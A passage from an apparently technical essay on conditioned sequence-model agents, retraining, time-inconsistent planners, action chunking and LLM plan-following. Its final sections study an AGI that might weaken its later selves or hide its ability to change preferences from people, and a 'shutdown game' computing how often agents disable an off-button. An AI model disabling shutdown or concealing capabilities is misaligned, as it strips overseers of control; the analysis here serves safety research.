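In the three-card game, the conditioned agent wins every game it opens with a diamond. When the developer trains the model on the agent's games, the rating of a first diamond therefore rises from 1/4 to 1, while the rating of a first heart stays at 1/2.

The first agent opened with a diamond one time in three. The conditioning formula multiplies that 1/3 by a rating of 1 and the 2/3 for hearts by a rating of 1/2, so the second agent plays each card equally often. Each further retraining doubles the odds of a diamond again. In the table, the forecast is the model's chance of winning before conditioning, and κ is the measure of incoherence from Douglas and colleagues, summed over the positions the agent reaches.

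| Times retrained | Forecast | First diamond | Success achieved | κ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 17/18 | 0.041 |

The model learns from the previous agent's games, so its forecast is always one round out of date. But successive agents differ less and less, so the gap between forecast and result shrinks from 0.29 to 0.04.

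Most of the fall in κ comes from the first retraining. By then the agent plays perfectly after opening with a diamond, so further conditioning can't change its play there, and both opening cards have correct ratings. Later rounds only make the agent open with a heart less often. An agent with correct ratings from the start would have opened with a diamond two times in three immediately, so the wrong forecast delays this agent by two rounds.

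Longer games take more retraining. In the ten-round version, the first agent opens with a diamond in one game out of 257, and the developer has to retrain it eight times before it does so in half its games. The ferry program improves at a similar pace. Its success rate rises from 58 percent to 64, 72 and 81 percent over three retrainings, as it learns that it always turns right on the coast road.

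The developer has to replace the old records, not just add to them. If half the training data in every round still came from the random players, the model would forecast a mixture of the random players and the agent, and the chance of a first diamond would level off at about 64 percent.

Retraining also stops an agent from treating a guess as knowledge. Only half of the imitation stock trader's own trades make a profit, so a model trained on records of those trades no longer predicts a profit every time. Douglas and colleagues show that a single exact retraining removes this error, provided that the hidden fact is random each time and independent of the agent's action. As in their padlock experiment, the agent still doesn't know the hidden fact, even when its forecast is correct.

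### Convergence to the best policy

Douglas and colleagues prove that an agent retrained in this way approaches a policy with the highest possible success rate, and that κ approaches zero. They make these assumptions:

- The task has a fixed starting state, a fixed number of steps, and finitely many states and actions.
- The only reward is success or failure at the end, and its probability depends on the final state and action.
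- The original policy gives every action some chance in every state.
- Each new policy has exactly the conditional probabilities that the previous policy implies.

The proof works backwards from the last choice. If p(a) is the chance of success after a final action a, then after k rounds

πₖ(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) · p(a)ᵏ.

If one action succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the odds of choosing the better one grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, and the other action eventually disappears. As the last choice settles, the ratings of the actions one step earlier settle too. The same argument then applies to those actions, and so on back to the first choice.

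The paper also states that equally good actions end up in their original proportions, but this is true only of the last choice. In the version of the card game where, after a first heart, a second heart always wins and a second diamond always loses, the first conditioned agent opens with a diamond one time in three and wins every game. Both openings then have a rating of 1, so further retraining changes nothing. The agent's early mistake does no harm, but it permanently keeps the agent from returning to the random players' even split.

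The same update was already known in reinforcement learning as reward-weighted regression. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that the update reaches the best policy if the program can represent every policy exactly. Their result covers more general rewards than success and failure.

Russo is more cautious about what happens in practice. Each exact round leaves the policy at least as good as before, but progress could stall if the policy collapses, because nothing forces the agent to keep trying rare actions. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, which rules this out, but a developer with a limited number of records doesn't have them.

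In the ten-round card game, training can easily eliminate a good action. If the developer records 100 games by the first agent, there is a 68 percent chance that none opens with a diamond. A model that fits those records exactly assigns zero probability to opening with a diamond, and later rounds of training cannot restore that action.

On Russo's two-armed bandit, with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the agent needs 110 rounds to raise its probability of pulling the better arm from 50 to 90 percent, even with unlimited data. With only 100 successful records per round, chance can also lead it to end up always pulling the worse arm. The probability of this is about 12 percent, according to a formula that population geneticists use for the spread of a slightly advantageous gene.

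Repetition also magnifies the effects of a badly chosen success criterion. In the earlier example with 99 volatile arms and one reliably good one, an agent conditioned on rewards above 0.8 would eventually always pull the good arm and average 0.9. With a threshold of 0.99, it would abandon the good arm and average 0.5.

A developer can collect new records more often and change the model less each time. If the developer makes only one small adjustment before running the agent again, the procedure is the same as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, except for the step size. Russo proves this by showing that the two training signals point in the same direction. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore makes the same correction, because it evaluates an early choice by what the current agent does next.

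### Training for many goals at once

Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning and goal-conditioned supervised learning also train an agent on its own attempts, but for many goals at once, and they relabel each attempt with the outcome it reached. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) prove that in deterministic environments the exact version of this method is optimal after one round and stays optimal, for the achievable commands that arise while the agent acts. If outcomes depend on chance, it may never become optimal.

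*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions and two outcomes, which can be pictured as two buttons and two lamps. Button A lights the red lamp 60 percent of the time and the blue lamp otherwise, while button B does the reverse. Half the commands are for red and half are for blue. The best policy is to press A for red and B for blue, which succeeds 60 percent of the time.

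Suppose the first agent presses the buttons at random. Of the attempts that lit the red lamp, 60 percent used button A, so the next agent presses A 60 percent of the time when asked for red. Likewise, it presses B 60 percent of the time when asked for blue. Across all commands, it still presses each button half the time. The next round of relabelled records therefore gives the same probabilities, and the agent stops improving at a success rate of 52 percent.

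Starting with a perfect agent doesn't help. It also presses each button half the time overall, so one round of training lowers its success rate from 60 to 52 percent.

If the developer instead keeps only attempts that achieved the requested outcome, the odds of pressing the right button grow by a factor of 1.5 in every round.

| Rounds | Right button, all attempts relabelled | Success | Right button, only successful attempts kept | Success |
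|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 69% | 54% |
| 5 | 60% | 52% | 88% | 58% |
| 10 | 60% | 52% | 98% | 60% |

This explains why the convergence results seem to disagree. The theorem of Douglas and colleagues covers a single goal, and each round builds on how often the previous agent took an action when pursuing that goal. Relabelling instead builds on how often the agent took the action across all its goals, which erases what it had learned about acting differently for different goals. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, because an action that can't lead to the goal has a rating of zero, however common it is.

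Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that keeping only attempts that met their own commands turns the method into reward-weighted regression, which converges. But this discards half the attempts at first in the lamp example, and it discards nearly all attempts when success is rare.

Some implementations may get the benefit by accident. They store past attempts and favor those with high returns when choosing new commands. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the store fills with attempts in which the agent was asked for 1 and achieved it, so the method again becomes reward-weighted regression. But if high returns require luck and trying for them often ends badly, favoring high-return attempts can lower the average return.

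A little randomness in the environment need not matter much. If each button lit its usual lamp 99 percent of the time, relabelling would give a success rate of 98.02 percent, against a best possible 99 percent. The 2025 paper proves that performance stays close to the best possible after any fixed number of rounds if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For an unlimited number of rounds, the proof needs further conditions, such as a unique best policy in the deterministic environment. The paper also covers a version that mixes a little random action into every update to approximate the Online Decision Transformer, which continues training on its own attempts.

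Near some random environments, however, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make the method's success rate jump. The paper finds such jumps where a slight change makes events with zero probability possible. These methods have still worked well on several tasks with some randomness. The 2022 paper leaves open which conditions make them useful when they aren't optimal.

### The tic-tac-toe experiment

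Douglas and colleagues used tic-tac-toe to test retraining. They first trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, then conditioned it on winning and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They recorded 10,000 of its games, trained the model on them, and repeated the process once. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The results are averages over four runs.

| Times retrained | Unconditioned model, moving first | Conditioned agent, moving first | Conditioned agent, moving second | Incoherence, moving first |
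|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 |

Retraining improved the agent's play, mostly in the first round. After one retraining, the unconditioned model scored 0.73, which was close, as expected, to the score of the conditioned agent whose games it had just learned from. After the second retraining, it scored 0.77, still below the 0.82 scored by the agent it was imitating.

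The measured incoherence fell and then rose above its starting value. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence approaches zero in the limit. Two rounds are too few to show whether it would have done so here, and a score of 0.83 against a random opponent leaves plenty of room for improvement.

The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from a better forecast. Retraining makes winning moves more common in the data, which improves play even when the forecast is already correct, as in the later rounds of the card game. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have corrected the ratings of the moves without changing how often each move appears in the original data.

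### Supplying the forecast directly

Retraining requires new attempts, which can be expensive or risky. A developer can instead calculate how the agent will behave later and use that in the conditioning formula. If Qπ(h, a) is the chance of success when the agent takes action a and then follows its own policy π, the corrected rule is

π(a|h) ∝ π0(a|h) · Qπ(h, a).

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, because the final choice doesn't depend on any later ones. In the card game, this immediately produces the agent that retraining takes two rounds to match. Unlike repeated retraining, a single calculation leaves the original habits in place.

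In larger problems, developers estimate these chances with a critic, a network that predicts how well an action will turn out. The benefit depends on which policy's later actions the critic predicts. In advantage conditioning, for example, the developer labels each recorded action by how much better it is than the average action at that point, then asks the model for an action with a high label.

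In the card game, a critic that evaluates cards under random later play rates a first heart at 1/2 and a first diamond at 1/4. An agent conditioned on better-than-average actions therefore always plays a heart first and wins half its games, fewer than with plain conditioning on success. A critic that evaluates cards under the best later play rates a first diamond at 1, so the agent plays three diamonds and always wins.

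The same is true when the sequence model proposes several actions and the critic picks one. A critic trained on the random players' results would pick the heart whenever it was proposed. The Q-learning Decision Transformer uses estimates that assume good later play, which is why relabelling helped it so much on the small grid.

Correcting the forecast all at once can also lower the success rate, as it does in the version of the card game where three diamonds win only 40 percent of the time. Retraining avoids this loss because it starts from the plain conditioned agent, which wins 48.3 percent of its games, and correctly forecasts that agent's behavior. The success rate rises to 48.6 percent after one round of retraining and eventually approaches 50 percent.

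### Training a planner whose aims change

The economic planner can also learn from her own record, as Hu and Zhou showed, but she then has to deal with later selves whose preferences differ from hers.

Suppose she has until day 3 to do a task. The effort has a value of −3 on the day she does it, and the later reward shrinks by 2 for each day she delays. Her β is ½, so putting the task off makes the effort seem 1.5 smaller, while each day of delay seems to shrink the reward by only 1. She would most like to do the task tomorrow, but she would rather do it today than in two days.

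| Rounds of training | Days on which she would do the task if it were still undone | Day on which she does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 1 and 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 |

At first she plans each day to do the task the next day, and ends up doing it on day 3. After one round she expects that any delay will last until day 3, so she does the task on day 0. But this forecast is also out of date, because her day-1 self would now do the task too. After the second round she accounts for that and waits until day 1. No self then gains by changing its choice, so she has become a sophisticated planner.

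The planner's behaviour jumps back and forth during training, but the training always ends. Her last choice is correct from the start because it requires no forecast, and each round corrects at least one more choice, working backwards. This is why Hu and Zhou can limit training to T − 1 rounds for T periods, or two rounds here. The card-playing agent never finishes in this sense because it only shifts its odds, while the planner switches completely to the action she now considers best.

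The same process occurs in a model of gambling, where the planner distorts probabilities instead of discounting the future. With strong distortion, a naive gambler starts playing because she expects to stop after losses, but she tends to stop after gains and continue after losses. After one round of training on her own behaviour, she no longer starts playing. She becomes fully sophisticated after two rounds, compared with one when the distortion is mild.

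A program can also work out the sophisticated plan directly. Lesmana and Pun explain that ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this when the criterion changes with the date. The value of a plan today then no longer follows simply from its value tomorrow, and improving individual choices no longer guarantees a better plan. Their method, backward policy iteration, starts with the last decision and works towards the present. At each date it finds the best action given the later choices already found, judged by the agent's criterion at that date.

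They show that the method ends at an equilibrium, and they test versions of it on an investment problem with a penalty for variance. They prefer equilibrium plans to precommitment when no commitment device is available, or when an agent acting for a person needs to reconsider as circumstances change. A plan fixed at the start may not suit later circumstances, especially over a long period.

For a conditioned agent with a fixed goal, this method adds nothing to ordinary dynamic programming, because the best plan at the start is still the best plan later. It matters when the operator changes the target along the way, though even then it may be the wrong fix. In the two-round game with the target left at 4 points, counting down the target helped far more than foreseeing the second-round gamble.

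### When foresight makes the result worse

Hu and Zhou also describe a problem in which every round of training costs the planner money. Suppose a prize is worth 100 on day 7 and 20 percent less for each day earlier that she takes it. Her β is again ½.

The planner counts any future prize at half its value. Before training, she naively plans to wait until day 7, when the prize will be worth 100, but she takes it on day 4 because 51.2 now is more than half of 100. After one round of training, she foresees that she will stop on day 4. Waiting until then is worth half of 51.2, or 25.6, so she takes the prize on day 1, when it is worth 26.2. After a second round, she foresees taking the prize on day 1. Waiting until then is worth only 13.1, so she takes it on day 0, when it is worth 21.

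As in the cinema-coupon example, she gives up early because she correctly expects to give up later. Here even her first self would be better off with the naive outcome, since a prize of 51 on day 4 is worth 26 to her on day 0. But she can't get it by planning, because it depends on the selves before day 4 wrongly expecting to wait longer.

In *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, Zhang (2023) gives an example in which the sophisticated plan is worse for every self before the final moment. At each moment the planner chooses a number between −1 and 1. Her cost at that moment is the product of that number, the sum of all later numbers, and a weight that switches between 1 and 6. Each self wants to minimize the total cost from its own moment onward.

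The only equilibrium is to choose 0 throughout, which gives a cost of zero. If the total still to come were positive, the current self would choose −1, since multiplying a positive total by a negative number reduces the cost. If the total were negative, the current self would choose 1. Every later self would do the same, so only a total of zero can persist.

A better plan, however, is to choose 1 while the weight is 1 and −1 while the weight is 6, with the weight-1 periods lasting three times as long. The total still to come then stays positive, and the reductions in cost while the weight is 6 exceed the increases while it is 1, so the cost from every moment before the end is below zero. But during a weight-1 period, the current self would lower its cost by choosing −1, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

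Zhang compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where two people who can't trust each other both end up worse off. The comparison makes him doubt the equilibrium approach, because the players here are the same person at different times and have no obvious reason not to cooperate. He doesn't propose a replacement, but suggests that a good plan should be consistent over time and not leave every self worse off than some other plan would.

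Naive planning can fail the same test. In Zhang's other example, the planner at time t wants her action at each later time s to equal 2(s − t), and she tries to minimize the total distance from that target. The target for the present moment is always 0, so the naive planner chooses 0 every time and keeps postponing the larger actions. If she instead chose T − t at each time t, where T is the end of the period, the total distance would be one-sixth smaller for every one of her selves.

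## Commitment devices

A planner that will later want something different can restrict its later choices, for example by agreeing with a friend on a forfeit for giving in. A conditioned agent with a fixed target has no such conflict, but it can still switch between two sensible courses of action and complete neither. Designers restrict agents from outside to prevent this, but that doesn't show whether an agent would choose to restrict itself.

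### Intermediate targets

*Waypoint Transformer* (Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) gives a conditioned model a nearby target instead of a distant goal. A separate network uses the current state and the final goal to predict where the recorded agents would be K steps later. The model then predicts the action an agent heading there would take.

In one example, an agent has to pass through a row of states, and at each step it either moves to the next state or stays put. If the recorded agents move on one time in ten, the conditioned agent does too, because they all reach the end eventually and conditioning on reaching it changes nothing. But if the target is to be exactly one state further along after five steps, the conditioned agent moves on at the first step one time in five, because in the records that fit, the move is equally likely to come at any of the five steps.

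The network computes a new waypoint after every action, so the agent isn't bound to any one waypoint for those five steps. This has the same effect as the deadline that moves every morning. The agent takes five steps per state on average, compared with ten in the data. If it kept each waypoint until it arrived and counted down the time left, it would take three.

Waypoints also help join parts of different trajectories. In the data for one simulated maze, AntMaze Large, fewer than 5 percent of the trajectories that pass through the start or goal area reach both. A waypoint where the two groups overlap gives the model a target that trajectories from the start do reach. Badrinath and colleagues report their largest gains on this maze and on a simulated kitchen with several chores. However, their network predicts an average position, which could fall inside a wall if the trajectories go around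 it on both sides. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead samples intermediate targets from a learned distribution. This joined trajectories well in several settings, but it does not replace dynamic programming in all of them.

### Committing to blocks of actions

A practice called action chunking commits many robots more firmly to their planned movements. The control program predicts a sequence of movements from the latest camera images and carries out several of them before it processes new images, sometimes half a second to a second later.

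Committing to a block of actions can help a program imitate a pause. Suppose a demonstrator always waits five steps before moving on. A program that sees only the present position learns to wait five times in six, so it moves immediately one time in six and is still waiting after ten steps 16 percent of the time. A program that commits to five waits and a move reproduces the pause exactly.

Committing to a block of actions makes an agent slower to react to surprises. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, measured both this drawback and the benefit of commitment with a simulated demonstrator who walks along a row of positions and pauses in the middle. They compared programs that committed to blocks of one to ten actions by how closely each reproduced the pauses. Blocks of ten did best when every move worked, blocks of five when a fifth of moves failed, and single actions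 when two-fifths failed.

They found the same pattern when a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block into position while random noise disturbed its movements.

| Method | Success without noise | With moderate noise | With strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a block, then predict again | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Predict again after every action | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Predict again, but stay close to the last prediction | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

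The paper's own method, in the last row, generates many candidate sequences at every step and favours those that resemble the previous choice and the output of a well-trained model. This is a soft commitment, which the robot can abandon when circumstances change. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) avoids the extra computation by starting each new prediction near the previous action sequence.

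More recent experiments suggest that executing actions in blocks mainly makes up for a short memory. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) that most such programs receive only the last one or two camera frames, while human demonstrators act on what they remember. In a simulated kitchen, a program with two frames of memory approached the light switch, then veered towards a stove knob and hit it. Both movements occurred in the demonstrations, but the program could not determine which one it had begun.

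To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the human demonstrators with demonstrators that used only information the program also had. In all four simulated tasks, the program then did best when it looked again after every or nearly every action. When the researchers added hidden plans and pauses to one of these demonstrators, longer blocks of actions helped again. Giving the program more memory also removed the advantage of longer blocks, including on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag.

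| Frames of memory | Actions before looking again | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the simulated tasks show the same reversal. A robot that remembers what it was doing can stay on course and still react.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) question whether commitment helps at all. They tested programs that choose a new action at every step, rather than following a fixed block of actions, but base it on an old camera image. Such a program succeeded in 94.0 percent of attempts on a set of 90 simulated tasks, compared with 89.2 percent for blocks of actions and 68.9 percent for a program that used the latest image. One reason is that the robot had made fewer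 mistakes when the older image was taken, so the image looks more like the demonstrations.

A fixed delay was not always enough. On a task that involved hanging up a tool, a fixed delay succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.2 percent for blocks. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the rate to 71.8 percent, which the researchers attribute to combining several different predictors.

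The two groups agree that human demonstrators' use of memory matters, but they disagree about whether longer memory is a remedy. Lazzati and colleagues, whose largest test used 50 demonstrations per task, say that programs given the full history usually perform very poorly. Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more demonstrations and found that extra data helped programs with long memories most. Longer memory may therefore be the better remedy only when there are enough demonstrations.

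### Written plans

Language-model agents often write a plan before they act. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, checked whether three models followed such plans when they were in the prompt but not enforced. On three of four benchmarks, the agents carried out the steps in the declared order in 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model (the paper's abstract gives 22 to 45). On simulated household tasks, the rate was 37 to 50 percent for plans of four or five steps but 5 to 21 percent for plans of six or seven. These rates are rough because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human judges, who also agreed only modestly with each other. An agent that departs from its plan isn't necessarily time-inconsistent, because it may have learned something on the way.

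The researchers then built programs that enforced the plan, each in a different way. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| How the agent used a plan | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixed plan, never revised | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Subgoals given to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% |
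| Several plans tried, best attempt kept | 91.8% | 40.0% |

Enforcing a plan helped on the household tasks, but a fixed plan helped least. The high score in the last row partly reflects extra attempts, since retrying the method with subgoals three times raised its score to 96.3 percent. With the other two models, fixed plans did better than step-by-step revision on software repairs, but revision did better on household tasks with all three models.

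A plan can also bind an agent to a step it performs badly. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to repair software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and check the result. Agents resolved more problems with this plan than without it, and repeating it to them every five steps helped further. But some agents wrote a faulty test, then kept changing the code to satisfy it and never succeeded. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and repaired the fault. Agents also did worse with a plan that lacked an important step than with no plan.

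Studies disagree about how often an agent should revise its plan. In *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025), a language model played a survival game and searched a partly hidden network. It did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned before every action or never. Paglieri and colleagues attribute part of the harm from constant planning to agents that backtrack or alternate between subgoals. *PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite in a simulated grid world, where updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered the success rate by 14.96 percent. However, that agent had been trained to use a plan updated at every step, which favoured frequent updates.

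The length of a useful commitment also depends on what the agent can predict. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared agents that planned using only observed facts with agents that guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. In a building with nine rooms and unknown connections, both succeeded about equally often. The guessing agents made many more failed moves, and without information about likely layouts they saved few calls to the model. With accurate statistics, such as one room lying west of another 83 percent of the time, guessing reduced calls by about 40 percent. The models treated these statistics almost as facts, so a long commitment would be riskier if the statistics were wrong.

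### Leaving a poor course

Memory helps an agent stay on a course, which is a disadvantage when the course is bad. A Decision Transformer whose early steps resemble a poor trajectory tends to continue in the same way. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) therefore lets the model drop part of its history. At each step, the model takes several lengths of history and estimates, for each, the highest return that training trajectories with the same recent history went on to achieve. It then chooses its action using the length with the highest estimate.

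In the version of the ferry example where only drivers from the village turn right, forgetting the town would let the model copy them at the fork. It wouldn't help at the junction in the town, though, because the model would still have no record of a successful trip that left by the coast road.

On six datasets from three simulated robots, the Elastic Decision Transformer averaged 63.4 points, compared with 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for Implicit Q-Learning. Its gains over the Decision Transformer came mostly from datasets that mixed good and bad attempts, where it had more bad history to discard. Adjusting the history length also helped. The model averaged 71.3 across eight datasets with an adjustable length, compared with 63.5 for a fixed history of twenty steps and 60.5 for five. Where outcomes depend on chance, however, seeking the highest return could make the model abandon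 a sound course of action for one that had once been lucky.

### Whether an agent would bind itself

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that knows its later selves will disagree with it. They argue that if the AGI's way of discounting emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. In their example, an agent that discounts hyperbolically plans on Monday to wait for a larger reward on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it takes a smaller one.

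An agent with time-inconsistent preferences could rewrite its discounting so that its later self keeps its current weights. It could also bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information. The weakened self would know what the earlier self wanted and that the earlier self was better able to judge, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a worse mistake. Weakening the later self works only if the earlier self can foresee most of the situations that will arise.

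Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences alone, at least for a while. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. It may have easier ways to bind its later self, or may want to hide from people that it can change its preferences. The change might take time that it could spend acquiring resources. Because clocks run differently at high speed or near a black hole, elapsed time may also not be a fixed standard for its new weights.

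The argument for commitment devices concerns an agent that compares its options and takes the one it prefers. Whether a conditioned agent adopts a device depends instead on how common the device is in the training data and how much it helped the agents recorded there. Those agents may have needed the device more or less than the conditioned agent does.

Suppose that after an opening diamond in the three-card game, players can lock in diamonds for the remaining rounds, but the lock jams one time in five and loses the game. Half the random players use the lock. Random players win 80 percent of the time with it and 25 percent without it, so the conditioned agent uses it 76 percent of the time. The agent then wins 85 percent of its games, whereas it would have won all of them without the lock. It commits unnecessarily, like Ali's Planner who distrusts a reliable Doer. If only 1 percent of the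 random players used the lock, the agent would use it just 3 percent of the time.

An agent whose target changes makes the opposite mistake. Suppose players in the two-round points game, with the target left at 4, can combine a safe opening with a promise to play safe again. The promise raises the recorded players' chance of reaching 4 points in total from 62.5 to 100 percent. The agent would gamble without the promise, so its chance rises from 25 to 100 percent. The conditioning formula uses the recorded players' chances, so it raises the agent's probability of promising by much less than the agent's own behaviour would justify.

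### The shutdown game

A similar calculation applies to steps that protect an agent's later selves from interference. In the shutdown game, one player tries to succeed at a task while another may press a button that ends the game. The first player can disconnect the button at the start, and an agent that maximised its chance of success would always disconnect it.

Suppose the second player presses the button in a tenth of games, and the first player otherwise succeeds half the time. Disconnecting the button then raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.50. If 1 percent of the recorded players disconnected it, a conditioned agent does so with probability

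0.01 × 0.50 / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.45) ≈ 0.011.

The rate rises only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Conditioning also does little to remove a harmful habit. If 99 percent of recorded agents press a useless button that destroys them one time in a hundred, and half of the survivors succeed, an agent conditioned on success still presses it 98.99 percent of the time.

The result holds only if the players who disconnect the button are no more skilled than the others. If they were experts who succeeded 90 percent of the time, the agent would disconnect the button 2 percent of the time, even though the button was no more dangerous.

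A stronger objection is that operators may ask for results that are rare or absent in the data. Suppose the second player has a 1 percent chance of pressing the button at each step, and the requested score takes a certain number of steps to collect. Players who disconnect the button at the start always reach that number of steps.

| Steps needed | Chance of getting that far with the button connected | Chance that the agent disconnects it |
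|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.6% |

This objection holds when the data contain enough such records. The agent seldom guards against a small threat, but it usually takes a rare step if success was almost impossible without that step. When no record achieved the requested score, the formula no longer determines the action. A network might generalize from shorter games and disconnect the button, or it might repeat the common behavior, and only experiments can show which.

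Small chances can also add up over many steps. Suppose the player has 100 opportunities to disconnect the button before anyone can press it, and the recorded players take each one with probability 1 percent. By the end, 63 percent of recorded players and 66 percent of conditioned agents have disconnected it. The agents' share is high, but it is almost entirely due to the recorded players' habit. An operator could cut it to about 1 percent by lowering the temperature to ½, but a lower temperature can also make an agent worse at its task, as it does in the three-card game.

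The objection from retraining also applies here. If the button still ends a tenth of games, each round of conditioning multiplies the odds of disconnecting it by 10/9. Assuming exact probabilities, the developer would have to retrain the agent 43 times before it disconnected the button in half its games. A small sample could also eliminate this behavior, as in the ten-round card game. With 100 recorded games per round, there is a 33 percent chance that the first agent disconnects the button in none of them. The original records may also come from agents already trained with reinforcement learning. If nine in ten of those agents disconnected the button, a conditioned agent would do so 91 percent of the time without any retraining.
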